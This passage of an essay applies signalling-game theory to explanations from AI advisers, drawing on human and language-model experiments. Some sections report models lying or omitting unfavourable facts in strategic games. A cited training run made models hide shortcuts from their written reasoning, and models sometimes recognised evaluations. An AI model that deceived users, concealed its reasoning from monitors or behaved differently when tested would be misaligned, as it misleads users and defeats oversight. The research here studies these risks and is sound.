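The learned model did significantly better in the road experiment but made no significant difference in the sandwich experiment. Drivers earned less with it, an average of $19.00 compared with $21.20 when the agent assumed they were rational. Azaria and colleagues say that a centre that cares about drivers can add their payoff to its own, but the centre would still decide whether to do so.

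Drivers almost ignored how long they had until their meeting, which should have mattered a great deal. Azaria and colleagues' rational model predicted the drivers' choices with a mean squared error of 0.89. The error fell to 0.295 when the model allowed for mistakes, to 0.194 when it allowed for other preferences, and to 0.065 when it allowed for both. Much of the failure therefore came from assuming that drivers cared only about money, an assumption PBE doesn't require. A game theorist could put the learned preferences into the drivers' payoffs and solve the game again.

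The experiment also made the user's task easier than it is in a signalling game, because participants were shown the correct posterior, already calculated from the agent's rule. The results show what people choose once they have the right beliefs, but not whether they would have reached those beliefs themselves.

Azaria and colleagues suggest starting with the rational model and testing it on 20 to 25 people. If the agent's payoff differs significantly from what rational users would have given it, collecting more data and fitting a model is worthwhile. Ten people were enough to show a difference in the road experiment, but a hundred were not enough in the sandwich experiment. A sample of 25 could miss a moderate departure from rationality, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the users are rational.

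### Telling and believing more than the theory allows

In laboratory experiments on cheap talk, participants have to draw the inferences themselves. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang published a test of Crawford and Sobel's model of a slightly biased agent in 2006. As the theory predicts, agents conveyed less information when their interests were further from the users'. But they revealed more in their messages than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and users relied on those messages more than in that equilibrium. Average payoffs were still very close to the equilibrium's. Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer found the same overcommunication in 2010. They also tracked where agents looked on the screen, and the pattern was consistent with people thinking only a few steps ahead.

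People also tend to be too trusting when information is withheld. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the unravelling argument in a 2021 study, using a game in which agents could reveal a number or withhold it but could not lie. Agents revealed good numbers and withheld worse ones. Many users were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers unless they received repeated feedback. People aren't always too trusting, though. Azaria and colleagues cite studies in which people discounted experts' advice, but also one in which they accepted advice from someone with a selfish interest in the outcome.

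Thinking only a step or two ahead can explain overcommunication. In the earlier example of heat pumps of different sizes, suppose the agent is biased by 0.1 towards larger ones. An agent that expects a credulous user adds 0.1 to the true size, up to the maximum of 1, and a user who expects this exaggeration subtracts 0.1 from the size the agent reports.

| Agent reports | User buys | User's average loss | Agent's average loss |
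|---|---|---|---|
| the true size | the reported size | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 too much | the reported size | 0.009 | under 0.001 |
| 0.1 too much | 0.1 less than reported | under 0.001 | 0.011 |
| "small" or "large", as in the two-grade equilibrium | the middle of the range | 0.031 | 0.041 |

In the first three rows, both sides do better than in equilibrium. Even the credulous user whom the agent exploits loses less than a third as much as the equilibrium user, because an agent with a small bias exaggerates only a little. In practice, some users will discount honest reports and others will simply make mistakes, which may be why Cai and Wang's participants earned no more than equilibrium predicts. Credulity is much more dangerous when the agent wants every sale. In the recommendation example at $p=0.4$, a user who follows all the advice loses 0.2 on average.

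Conradie and colleagues, who formalised the historian's rule for reading royal propaganda, use a similar hierarchy of reasoning in their model of November 2026, with five levels of strategic awareness. The agent in the model wants the user to believe something favourable. By habit, it tells the truth when the truth is favourable. Otherwise it makes a favourable claim that its habit connects to the true state, or admits the truth if no such claim exists.

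1. The agent follows its habit and the user believes it.
2. The agent realises that the user is credulous, so it can make any favourable claim it likes.
3. The agent follows its habit, but the user knows the habit and applies the historian's rule, listing every state that could have led to the claim.
4. The agent knows that the user makes such lists, and picks the claim that produces the most favourable one. The user doesn't suspect this.
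5. The user does suspect it. They can then identify the truth only if no claim open to the agent would have put a favourable state on the list.

Scepticism helps the user at the third level and can mislead them at the fourth, although they reason in the same way at both. Conradie and colleagues also consider two rival speakers addressing one listener, where the truth favours one speaker and each is strategic but assumes that the other acts out of habit. Under certain conditions the other speaker then wins, because the favoured one simply tells the truth while its rival tailors a claim to mislead the listener. Once each speaker knows that the other is strategic, their habits no longer constrain them, and the analysis becomes an ordinary search for equilibrium. In the paper's example, that equilibrium requires both speakers to choose at random between two claims. Equilibrium is thus the highest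 of these levels of reasoning, and the laboratory evidence suggests that most people stop at a lower one.

### What an explanation can add

Researchers have also tested how people use explanations of an AI system's predictions when nobody chose the explanations to influence users. *Explanations are a Means to an End* uses decision theory to measure how much an explanation could have helped in such experiments. Let $R_X$ be the average payoff of a rational user who sees the features $X$ of each case and knows how they relate to the truth, and let $R_\varnothing$ be the average payoff of one who knows only the prior. An explanation of those features could add at most $R_X-R_\varnothing$. If $X$ revealed whether the advice in the recommendation example was sound, this difference would be 0.4 at either prior.

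For a rational user who already has the features and the prediction $\hat Y$, an explanation $Z$ calculated from them adds nothing:

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}.$$

A fully rational user could have worked out this kind of explanation without help, so receiving it can't change what they know. The paper concludes that anyone who offers such explanations must be assuming that users are not fully rational. That doesn't hold when the agent has private information. A household can't work out from the brochure what else the agent has found, so even a fully rational household can learn from the agent's explanation.

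The paper describes several kinds of less rational user. A misinformed user sees only a blurred version of the features, like a doctor who overlooks details in an X-ray. An explanation helps this user if its relation to the truth is easier to grasp than that of the features. A misoptimising user has the right beliefs but doesn't reliably choose the best action, and an explanation can help them judge when to accept the system's prediction. A third kind of user doesn't know how the features or the predictions relate to the truth. They can't check an explanation against anything, so the explanation has to state the useful fact directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

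How much people can gain also depends on how much of the available information they already use. The paper reanalyses two earlier studies. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews without help, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting words at random raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanations' content, such as closer reading. In the other study, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and most contained little information that people's judgements had not already captured.

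### Explanations that make decisions worse

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, found that a free explanation can leave users worse off on average, which should never happen to rational users because they can always ignore it. In their first study, 607 laypeople decided whether to keep 10 units of money or invest them with a borrower. An investment returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI system's prediction, and then faced the first ten borrowers again without help. One group also saw how much each trait had contributed to the prediction, as estimated by LIME. Participants didn't learn the results until the end.

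| Share of decisions that maximised earnings | Before | With the AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations showed that high competitiveness counted against a borrower, which participants already believed. When the system predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people who saw explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so participants in effect counted it twice, and they continued to give it too much weight after they stopped seeing explanations.

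The second study asked 153 property experts how much a balcony, the city and the local share of green voters added to an apartment's price per square metre. Between the first and last rounds, experts who had seen explanations changed their estimates by an average of €299, compared with €165 for those who had seen only predictions. The experts who had seen explanations also gave an explanation more weight in their later beliefs when it agreed with their earlier view of whether the feature raised or lowered the price (0.47) than when it disagreed (0.30). For beliefs they held confidently, the weights were about 0.45 and 0.15.

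Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias and a departure from Bayes' rule. But a Bayesian who doubted the system's competence might do something similar. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that balconies raise prices, and thinks the system is equally likely to be always right or to answer at random. If the system agrees about balconies, the probability that it is competent rises to 62%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 29%, and the expert should give its later explanations less weight. The experts saw explanations for eight apartments, so part of the asymmetry may have been a reasonable inference about the system's type. This defence works less well for the first study's participants, because they would have done better without the explanations.

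The experts also applied what they had learned where it might not hold. After seeing explanations for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne, they priced one in Chemnitz, an eastern city with a very different market. When the district had few green voters, they estimated €3,140 on average, while experts who had seen only predictions estimated €5,141. When it had many, they estimated €6,092 and the other group €4,600. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. But the estimates show that explanations can change the beliefs a user brings to the next problem, whereas the basic signalling game takes the prior as given.

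Experience may not protect people from a persuasive explanation. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The research suggests that AI systems that give reasons may lead to worse decisions than systems that only make a recommendation.

### Explanations that people avoid or undervalue

In the cases so far, the user has read the explanation. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) let people choose whether to see one. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI system's risk predictions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% asked to see the prediction when given the choice, but only about 45% asked for the explanation.

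Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than others to see the prediction and less keen to see the explanation. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. Seeing it could reduce their bonus, because participants were more likely to override the system's profit-maximising recommendation when explanations revealed that it penalised non-white or female borrowers. The difference between participants with a repayment bonus and the others almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced race and gender. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the registered plan for about 2,500 participants, proposed using odd and even phone numbers as the arbitrary details.

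PBE can model such a user, because the payoff $v(t,m,a)$ can depend on the explanation as well as the outcome. The game would then need an extra step in which the user decides whether to open the explanation. An agent that knows what users would rather not learn could put those facts in the explanation and count on nobody opening it.

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict, but participants still made a mistake. They considered a loan that the system had labelled high risk, and said what they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in the borrower's employment was the reason. They were then told, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason for the label, the label was probably wrong. But the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only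 when the experimenter took them through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

To value the explanation correctly, participants had to imagine each possible answer and work out what they would conclude from it. Similarly, a user in a signalling game has to interpret a brief explanation or a silence by imagining what a different type of agent would have said. The experiment suggests that people often don't think to reason this way, although they can follow the reasoning when someone explains it.

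### What the equilibrium can still predict

One defence of equilibrium is that explanations can remain informative even if some users don't reason well. Suppose in the recommendation example that a share $r$ of users follow detailed explanations and decline brief ones. The rest do the same thing whatever the agent says, either because they don't read explanations or because they believe all of them. If the agent can't tell users apart, giving detail raises a sound agent's chance of a sale by $r$ and takes effort worth 0.2, so it will give detail as long as at least one user in five responds to the difference. For a flawed agent, detail is still not worth the effort. Separation would thus survive even if only 45% of users read explanations, provided that half of those readers drew the right conclusion. However, at $p=0.4$, users who follow all explanations still lose 0.2 on average, while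 those who follow only detailed ones gain 0.4.

Another defence is that a learned model describes how people responded to past agents. Suppose that, at $p=0.4$, users have followed 90% of detailed explanations and 30% of brief ones. Sound agents then give detail and flawed ones don't, and users gain 0.18 on average. Now suppose better software reduces a flawed agent's effort for a detailed case from 1.2 to 0.5. Detail would raise its chance of a sale by 0.6, which now outweighs the effort, so it starts to give detail too. If users went on responding as before, they would lose 0.18 on average. The model would predict that they do, because it doesn't include why they trusted detail. In Azaria and colleagues' experiments each person played only once, so nobody could adjust. Equilibrium analysis is a way to work out where such adjustments could stop.

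Equilibrium can also serve as a benchmark even if it doesn't describe how people think. It correctly predicted that Cai and Wang's agents would reveal less as interests diverged, and it came close to predicting their average payoffs, though it was wrong about the messages. Similarly, the rational user in *Explanations are a Means to an End* shows how much there was to gain from an explanation, which helps distinguish a useless explanation from a useful one that people misread.

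The claim that people eventually learn to play an equilibrium needs different evidence. Some learning algorithms reach an equilibrium in simple signalling games, but to learn, people need to find out how their decisions turned out. Bauer and colleagues withheld that information while people were deciding, so their results, like those of Azaria and colleagues, are little evidence of how people would play with more experience. The study of silence by Jin, Luca and Martin is more relevant because feedback made its users more sceptical.

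A direct test could use the recommendation example. People would play it at $p=0.4$ for many rounds, with a new partner each time, and learn after each round whether the advice was sound. Once most users follow detailed explanations and decline brief ones, the experimenter would reduce the flawed agent's effort for giving detail from 1.2 to 0.7, without changing the wording of the explanations. In the equilibrium that survives the D1 refinement, flawed agents then give detail two-thirds of the time and users follow it 70% of the time. Users who take explanations at face value would still follow every detailed one, as would a model fitted to the earlier rounds. If users become warier as soon as they hear about the change, they are reasoning about the agent's incentives. If they become warier only after some bad purchases, they are learning from experience, and equilibrium at best predicts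 where they will end up.

The test should also vary what users know. One group could see the correct posterior, as Azaria's drivers did. A second could see how often each type of agent gives each explanation, and a third could see only the agents' payoffs. A failure in the first group would suggest that the cause is users' preferences or mistakes in choosing. If only the second and third groups failed, the problem would be in applying Bayes' rule. If only the third group failed, people could interpret an agent's habits but not predict them from its payoffs. In that case, publishing how often agents give detailed explanations for flawed advice might help users more than disclosing commissions.

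## Language models as explainers and as users

Language models already write explanations for other language models to read. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) point to health insurance, where hospitals increasingly use AI to write claims and 84% of insurers use it to screen them. Several experiments have had models play the agent or the user, with payoffs chosen by the researchers, so we can compare the models' play with the theory.

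### Exaggeration that a user could undo

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight models play the agent in Crawford and Sobel's game. The agent wants the user to choose a number that is higher than the user's ideal number by a known amount, the bias. Each model received the ideal number, its bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message. In the table, information runs from 0, when messages reveal nothing, to 1, when they reveal the ideal number. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules too often.

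| Bias | Most grades possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically added their bias to the ideal number and stated the sum, instead of giving vague grades. An agent that thinks one step ahead and expects a credulous user would do the same. A user who knows about this habit can subtract the bias, so the models' messages reveal more than equilibrium allows, as people's messages do in laboratory experiments. But the models' messages were mostly bare numbers, so some may have been recommendations rather than false reports.

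Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their payoff made almost no difference. But when given a hint about the number of grades in the equilibrium, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. The reasoning models can therefore find the equilibrium, but they don't search for it without such a hint.

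*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also finds that play differs widely between models. In its bluffing game, a player holds a number from 1 to 6 and may claim a higher one. Challenging a bluff wins 4 points and challenging a true claim loses 2, so in the equilibrium the paper computes, a third of the claims worth challenging are bluffs.

### A tournament with costly checking

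In MixTalk, the game Mahmud and colleagues designed, the agent knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It chooses which ones to state, truthfully or not, and each statement slightly reduces its payoff. Half of the facts are checkable. The user can check a few of the agent's claims, which reduces the user's payoff, and then estimates every fact. Accurate estimates raise the user's payoff, while the agent gains if the user overestimates certain facts and loses if a check exposes a false claim.

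Five models played both roles, with 90 rounds per pairing in each version. The table covers the 12-fact version. Its last three columns weight facts by their importance to the agent, and the last two also account for how far each claim was from the truth.

| Model | Payoff as agent | Payoff as user | Facts left out | Falsehood in checkable claims | Falsehood in uncheckable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
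| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Over both versions, Grok and Kimi ranked highest as agents, and Gemini and GPT-5 mini ranked highest as users. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill in one role is "largely inverse" to skill in the other. That fits four of the models, but GPT-4.1 mini, the only one without reasoning, did poorly in both roles. The models differed much more as users than as agents.

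Of the four models that made false claims, three made them more often when the user couldn't check, as theory predicts. GPT-4.1 mini made none, even though the game rewards exaggeration. This suggests that the larger GPT-4.1 may also have been honest in Bańka and Chudziak's experiment more out of habit than because of the threat of audits.

Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair, with Grok as agent and GPT-5 mini as user. When claims were free and the user could not check anything, Grok made far more false claims. When the user automatically saw the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, false claims largely disappeared, but Grok left out more of the unfavourable facts. The user's estimates were most accurate under the second rule and least accurate when claims were free.

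Cheap-talk theory predicts the loss of accuracy but not the amount of lying, since the agent can say anything in a babbling equilibrium. The increase in omissions fits less well with unravelling, in which silence doesn't help the agent because users assume the worst. Making claims still seems to have carried a penalty under the second rule, which could justify some silence. But the users also weren't very suspicious. In the 24-fact version of the original game, agents left out facts with at least half of the total weight, and Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, as users, estimated the missing facts to be very close to the average.

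Advice can improve a model's play as a user. The researchers gave Grok statistics on how often the best user in each round had checked claims. In the 24-fact version, this reduced its checking costs by 19% and raised its payoff by 6%. However, Grok was responding to the agents' original messages, so the agents could not exploit its new habits.

### How close models come to the best policy

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based their tests on Bayesian persuasion, the theory behind the design view. One model argued for a controversial claim, and another, acting as the user, gave its opinion on a seven-point scale. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as the user, DeepSeek-R1 shifted the user's opinions by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o shifted them by 0.06 and 0.62 points. Rewarding a still smaller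 model for successful persuasion during training raised its three-round average from 0.21 to 0.38. It also became more persuasive with two users that weren't part of its training.

These figures measure the change from the user's starting opinion, not the distance from the best possible policy. They also suggest that the users didn't behave as the theory assumes. A Bayesian user with a correct prior who knows the agent's policy doesn't become more favourable on average. If such a user picks the nearest of seven options, rounding can shift the average, but by less than a point, and DeepSeek-R1 achieved a shift of 1.27. With Mistral-7B as the user, even the small untrained model achieved a shift of 1.21 with a single message, compared with 1.48 for DeepSeek-R1. In these tests, the size of the shift depended more on which model was the user than on which model was persuading.

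*Information Bargaining* (2025) compared five language models' answers with published solutions to persuasion games. Across 62 settings, only o3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that correlated closely enough with those solutions to pass the paper's test.

### Models as stand-ins for human users

A developer could also use a language model to predict how people will respond to an explanation. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of models on 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned version, trained further on what people approve of.

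One of the games was a 20-round persuasion game with 3,180 decisions. A seller who knows whether a product is good sends a message to a person, who then decides whether to buy. The seller profits from any sale. In a single round the only equilibrium is babbling, but over 20 rounds the seller can earn a reputation.

| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion game, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
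| Persuasion game, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion game, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |

The aligned models' lead in the first round of the persuasion game is small enough to be chance, but they have a clear advantage in games played only once. In those games, their predictions correlated more strongly with Nash equilibrium (0.41) than the base models' predictions did (0.28). People's choices correlated with equilibrium at 0.62. Alignment therefore seems to move predictions towards equilibrium play, which makes them more accurate when people play that way and less accurate when people respond to a history of bluffs and disappointments. Shapira and colleagues didn't measure the distance from equilibrium in the persuasion game.

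A model can predict better than another and still predict poorly. The overall comparison for the persuasion game includes only 36 of the 120 pairs of models. The researchers excluded pairs in which either model assigned too little probability to the permitted answers, or in which neither model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.3 with people's choices.

Models can imitate some human biases if the prompt describes them precisely. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models judge cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Without special instructions, large models' beliefs correlated moderately with an approximate Bayesian calculation. When given a formula for a bias, such as keeping beliefs too close to the prior, large models could roughly follow it, but small ones needed training.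 However, a program revealed all the evidence in a fixed order, so the models did not have to infer why an agent had chosen to show it, as a signalling game requires.

### When the agent doesn't know its own reasons

All these games assume that the agent knows its type. That assumption is safe when the type is a number in the prompt. But if a user asks a model why it recommended a heat pump, the type includes whatever caused the recommendation, which the model may not be able to access. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how hidden factors, such as a model's general tendencies, can shape both a decision and its explanation. The explanation may be plausible but leave out the real cause. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that asking for an explanation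 may change the decision.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's judgement of a similar patient, with and without the explanation. If $A_1$ is its accuracy with the explanation and $A_0$ its accuracy without, the score is the share of errors that the explanation removes:

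$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The average was 43% for diabetes cases and 6% for moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

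Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take the drop as evidence of some self-knowledge, but explanations from a model with no inside knowledge still gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. The test also can't show whether GPT-5.2 concealed its reason or didn't know it.

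A signalling game can include an uncertain agent if we define the agent's type as what it believes. Suppose that at $p=0.4$ an honest agent judges correctly 80% of the time whether its recommendation is sound, and gives detail when it believes the recommendation is sound. Out of 100 recommendations, 44 come with detail, and 12 of those are flawed. The user should still follow all 44, but gets 0.2 on average instead of the 0.4 they would get if the agent always judged correctly.

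Penalties for false explanations have a different effect when the agent doesn't know its own type. Suppose an audit exposes every flawed recommendation in time, and the agent gains 1 when its detailed case is right and loses 3 when it is wrong. An agent that knew its type would never incur the penalty, but this one would lose 0.09 on average each time it gave a detailed case. It would do better to be brief about everything, and the user would then miss 32 good recommendations in every 100.

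Training can also make a model less open about what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts taken without any mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, as one would expect if the pressure had penalised admissions.

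### What games with fixed payoffs leave open

A deployed assistant has no payoff table in its prompt. Its aims depend on its training, on instructions from the business that uses it, and perhaps on habits that serve neither. The models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment adjusted precisely to the bias they were given but hardly reacted to an instruction to maximise their payoff. So a user who learns that an assistant's provider earns a commission still doesn't know whether the commission affects the explanations.

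The penalties in these games were also only points, which changed an agent's score without changing the agent. A hospital whose AI system submits a false claim could lose a contract, and the developer might then change the model by retraining it.

One advantage of studying language models rather than human agents is that testers can run the same model on thousands of cases and count how often it gives each explanation when its advice is sound and when it is flawed. These frequencies estimate $\sigma$, which the user needs for Bayes' rule, without requiring a theory of the model's payoffs. The estimate is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models recognised an evaluation. The estimate also goes out of date when the developer changes the model or its instructions.

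## What is stable and what the agent ought to say

Users can learn what to infer from an explanation by counting how often a model gives each one, but the counts don't show whether the model should be giving it. In the pooling equilibrium of the recommendation example at $p=0.6$, an agent with a flawed recommendation will cite the efficiency rating, although the user would be better off hearing that the pump is the wrong one. What the agent ought to say isn't always what helps the user most, since a false statement can sometimes lead someone to the right choice. A PBE specifies only what the agent will say, and only after somebody has supplied the payoffs.

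### Advice that depends on what the user expects

Suppose a developer wants its agent to do right by users and consults the equilibria at $p=0.6$. If users expect separation, a sound agent has to give detail, or they will turn down a good pump. If they expect pooling, they follow brief explanations, so giving detail achieves nothing. When a flawed agent can't withdraw its recommendation and says the true sentence about the efficiency rating, users who expect separation decline and are unharmed, but users who expect pooling buy the wrong pump and lose 1.

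One agent can't change these expectations, but a developer whose system answers millions of people might, by publishing a policy and following it every time. The developer then has to choose between equilibria, and the choice depends on how much weight it gives to users. Pooling, where explanations are uninformative, gives the agent 1 and the user 0.2, a total of 1.2. Separation gives the agent 0.48 on average and the user 0.6, a total of 1.08. A developer that counts both sides equally would therefore choose pooling, while one that puts users first would choose separation. At $p=0.4$ the conflict disappears, since neither side loses from separation.

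### Payoffs come before equilibria

So far, the agent has wanted users to follow its advice. Suppose instead that the developer builds the agent to inform users. The user states how likely the recommendation is to be sound, and the agent's payoff is the probability the user assigns to the truth, minus the same effort as before.

If every agent is brief at $p=0.6$, a sound agent gets 0.6, but it would get 0.8 by giving detail if the user was convinced. A flawed agent gets 0.4 from being brief and would get less than zero from giving detail, whatever the user believed. Only the sound agent could gain from detail, so the intuitive criterion now rules out pooling and leaves separation as the only equilibrium. The criterion allowed pooling when the agent wanted to be followed.

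The user, the prior and the effort are the same in both games, so the decisive choice was the agent's aim, which the developer picked before there was any game to solve. A developer could pick other aims. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, for instance, treats explanations as a place for advertising. We can use game theory to work out what an agent paid by advertisers would say, but not to decide whether anyone should build it.

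### Lying and misleading

In a PBE, an explanation means whatever users can infer from it. If all agents in a cheap-talk game swapped the words "sound" and "flawed", every statement would be false, but users who knew about the swap would be as well informed as before. To call these agents liars, we need meanings that don't come from the game.

Amadae (2018), in *Game Theory, Cheap Talk and Post-Truth Politics*, contrasts two accounts of why people tell the truth. David Lewis and later game theorists hold that people tell the truth when their interests align with the listener's, and mislead when that serves them better. John Searle holds that anyone who makes a statement commits to its truth, and that a liar exploits the fact that others honour that commitment. Amadae sides with Searle and tentatively suggests that the strategic account could rationalise post-truth politics.

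*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) adds a language to the game. For every set $S$ of types, there is a message $m_S$ that everyone understands to mean "the type is in $S$". If the true type is $t$, then $m_S$ is a lie when $t$ is not in $S$, and true when it is. It is the whole truth when $S$ contains only $t$. These definitions don't depend on the agent's intentions or the user's reaction. Many philosophers also require a lie to be intended to deceive, but Sobel cites an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay that partly supports the simpler definition. Of the eight stories they asked people to judge, the four most often classed as lies were those in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

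Deception does depend on the user's beliefs. Message $m$ is deceptive for an agent of type $t$ if some other message $n$ would have left the user closer to the truth, in the sense that

$$\mu(\cdot\mid m)=\lambda\,\mu(\cdot\mid n)+(1-\lambda)\,\rho,\qquad 0\le\lambda<1,$$

where $\rho$ gives no probability to $t$, and $\mu(t\mid n)$ is above zero. With two types, this just means that $n$ would have given the truth a higher probability. A message is damaging if another message would have led the user to an action that is better for them, given the true type.

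Suppose the agents pool at $p=0.6$ and detail would have convinced the user. Under these definitions, the sound agent's brief explanation is deceptive and the flawed agent's is not, which is odd because most people would say that the flawed agent is misleading the user. The sound agent's explanation counts as deceptive because it leaves the probability of the truth at 0.6, when detail would have raised it to 1. The flawed agent's does not, because its only alternative would have misled the user even more.

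If agents had a way to say "don't buy this pump" that users would believe, the flawed agent's true remark about the efficiency rating would become deceptive and damaging, though still not a lie. Whether an agent deceives therefore depends on what else it could have said. A developer that gives its system no way to express doubt about a recommendation can't defend the system by saying it never deceives.

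A true message can also harm a user without deceiving them. In the two-grade game about pump sizes, "small" covered sizes below 0.3, and users bought 0.15 after "small" and 0.65 after "large". If a house needs 0.35, the true message "large" leads the user to buy a pump that is 0.30 too big, while the false message "small" would lead them to buy one that is only 0.20 too small. An agent that told this lie would help that user. But if every agent did so, users would learn that "small" covers more houses and would buy larger pumps when they heard it.

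Equilibrium beliefs are correct on average, which raises the question of whether a signal can deceive in equilibrium. The blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives the example of a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey have adapted and see the signal as equally likely to come from a mate or a predator, it no longer misleads them about which one they face. Sobel defines lying and deception separately. Under his definitions, the predator's signal can't be a lie because it has no accepted meaning, and it is deceptive only if another signal would have left the prey with more accurate beliefs. A seller's inflated claims, by contrast, are lies but don't deceive buyers if the buyers fully discount them.

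In other equilibria, users know that they will sometimes be deceived. In the game without a pure equilibrium, flawed agents gave detail two-thirds of the time, and users correctly estimated that a detailed recommendation had a one-half chance of being sound. A flawed agent that gives detail still deceives the user it is talking to, because a brief explanation would have revealed the flaw.

### Honesty as a rule and honesty as a cost

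One way to require honesty in the game is to remove every false message from the agent's choices. Sobel gets the same effect by making the payoff from lying so low that no type would lie. The game then becomes one of verifiable disclosure, in which the receiver can infer bad news from silence. But requiring honesty does not prevent pooling at $p=0.6$, because the efficiency rating is true for every agent there.

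A rule against deception would go further. Sobel proves that an agent with finitely many messages can always avoid deceiving, whatever the user's beliefs. If users would believe a warning, the rule would oblige a flawed agent to give one. But the rule has no force when users ignore explanations, because every message then leaves them equally far from the truth. It is also harder to enforce, because an auditor can detect a lie by comparing the words with the facts, but to detect deception the auditor must also know what users would have believed after other explanations.

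The alternative is to let the agent lie, but with a lower payoff when it does. Suppose that $p=0.4$ and that a detailed explanation takes no effort and includes the claim that the figures favour the pump, which is false if the recommendation is flawed. A flawed agent that makes this claim has its payoff reduced by $c$. If $c$ is above 1, this reduction is larger than the gain from a sale, and full separation is possible, as under a strict rule. If $c$ is between 0 and 1, the equilibrium that survives the D1 refinement is a hybrid like the earlier one for a cost of 0.7. Flawed agents tell the lie two times in three, and users follow detailed explanations with probability $c$.

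Raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore makes users follow detailed explanations more often, which benefits sound agents, but it doesn't reduce lying, and the user's payoff stays at 0. Once the cost passes 1, separation raises the user's payoff to 0.4. A modest fine or a mild aversion to lying could therefore leave users no better off.

When agents can exaggerate by degrees, even a small cost can help. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. It may come from audits, from the work of falsifying evidence or from a dislike of lying, and it grows faster than the size of the lie. Take the pump-size game again, and let an agent that claims size $s$ when the right size is $t$ lose an extra $k(s-t)^2$. A slightly larger exaggeration $e$ adds to the agent's loss at a rate of $2ke$. Persuading the user to buy a slightly larger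 pump is worth $2b$. The two balance at

$$e=\frac bk.$$

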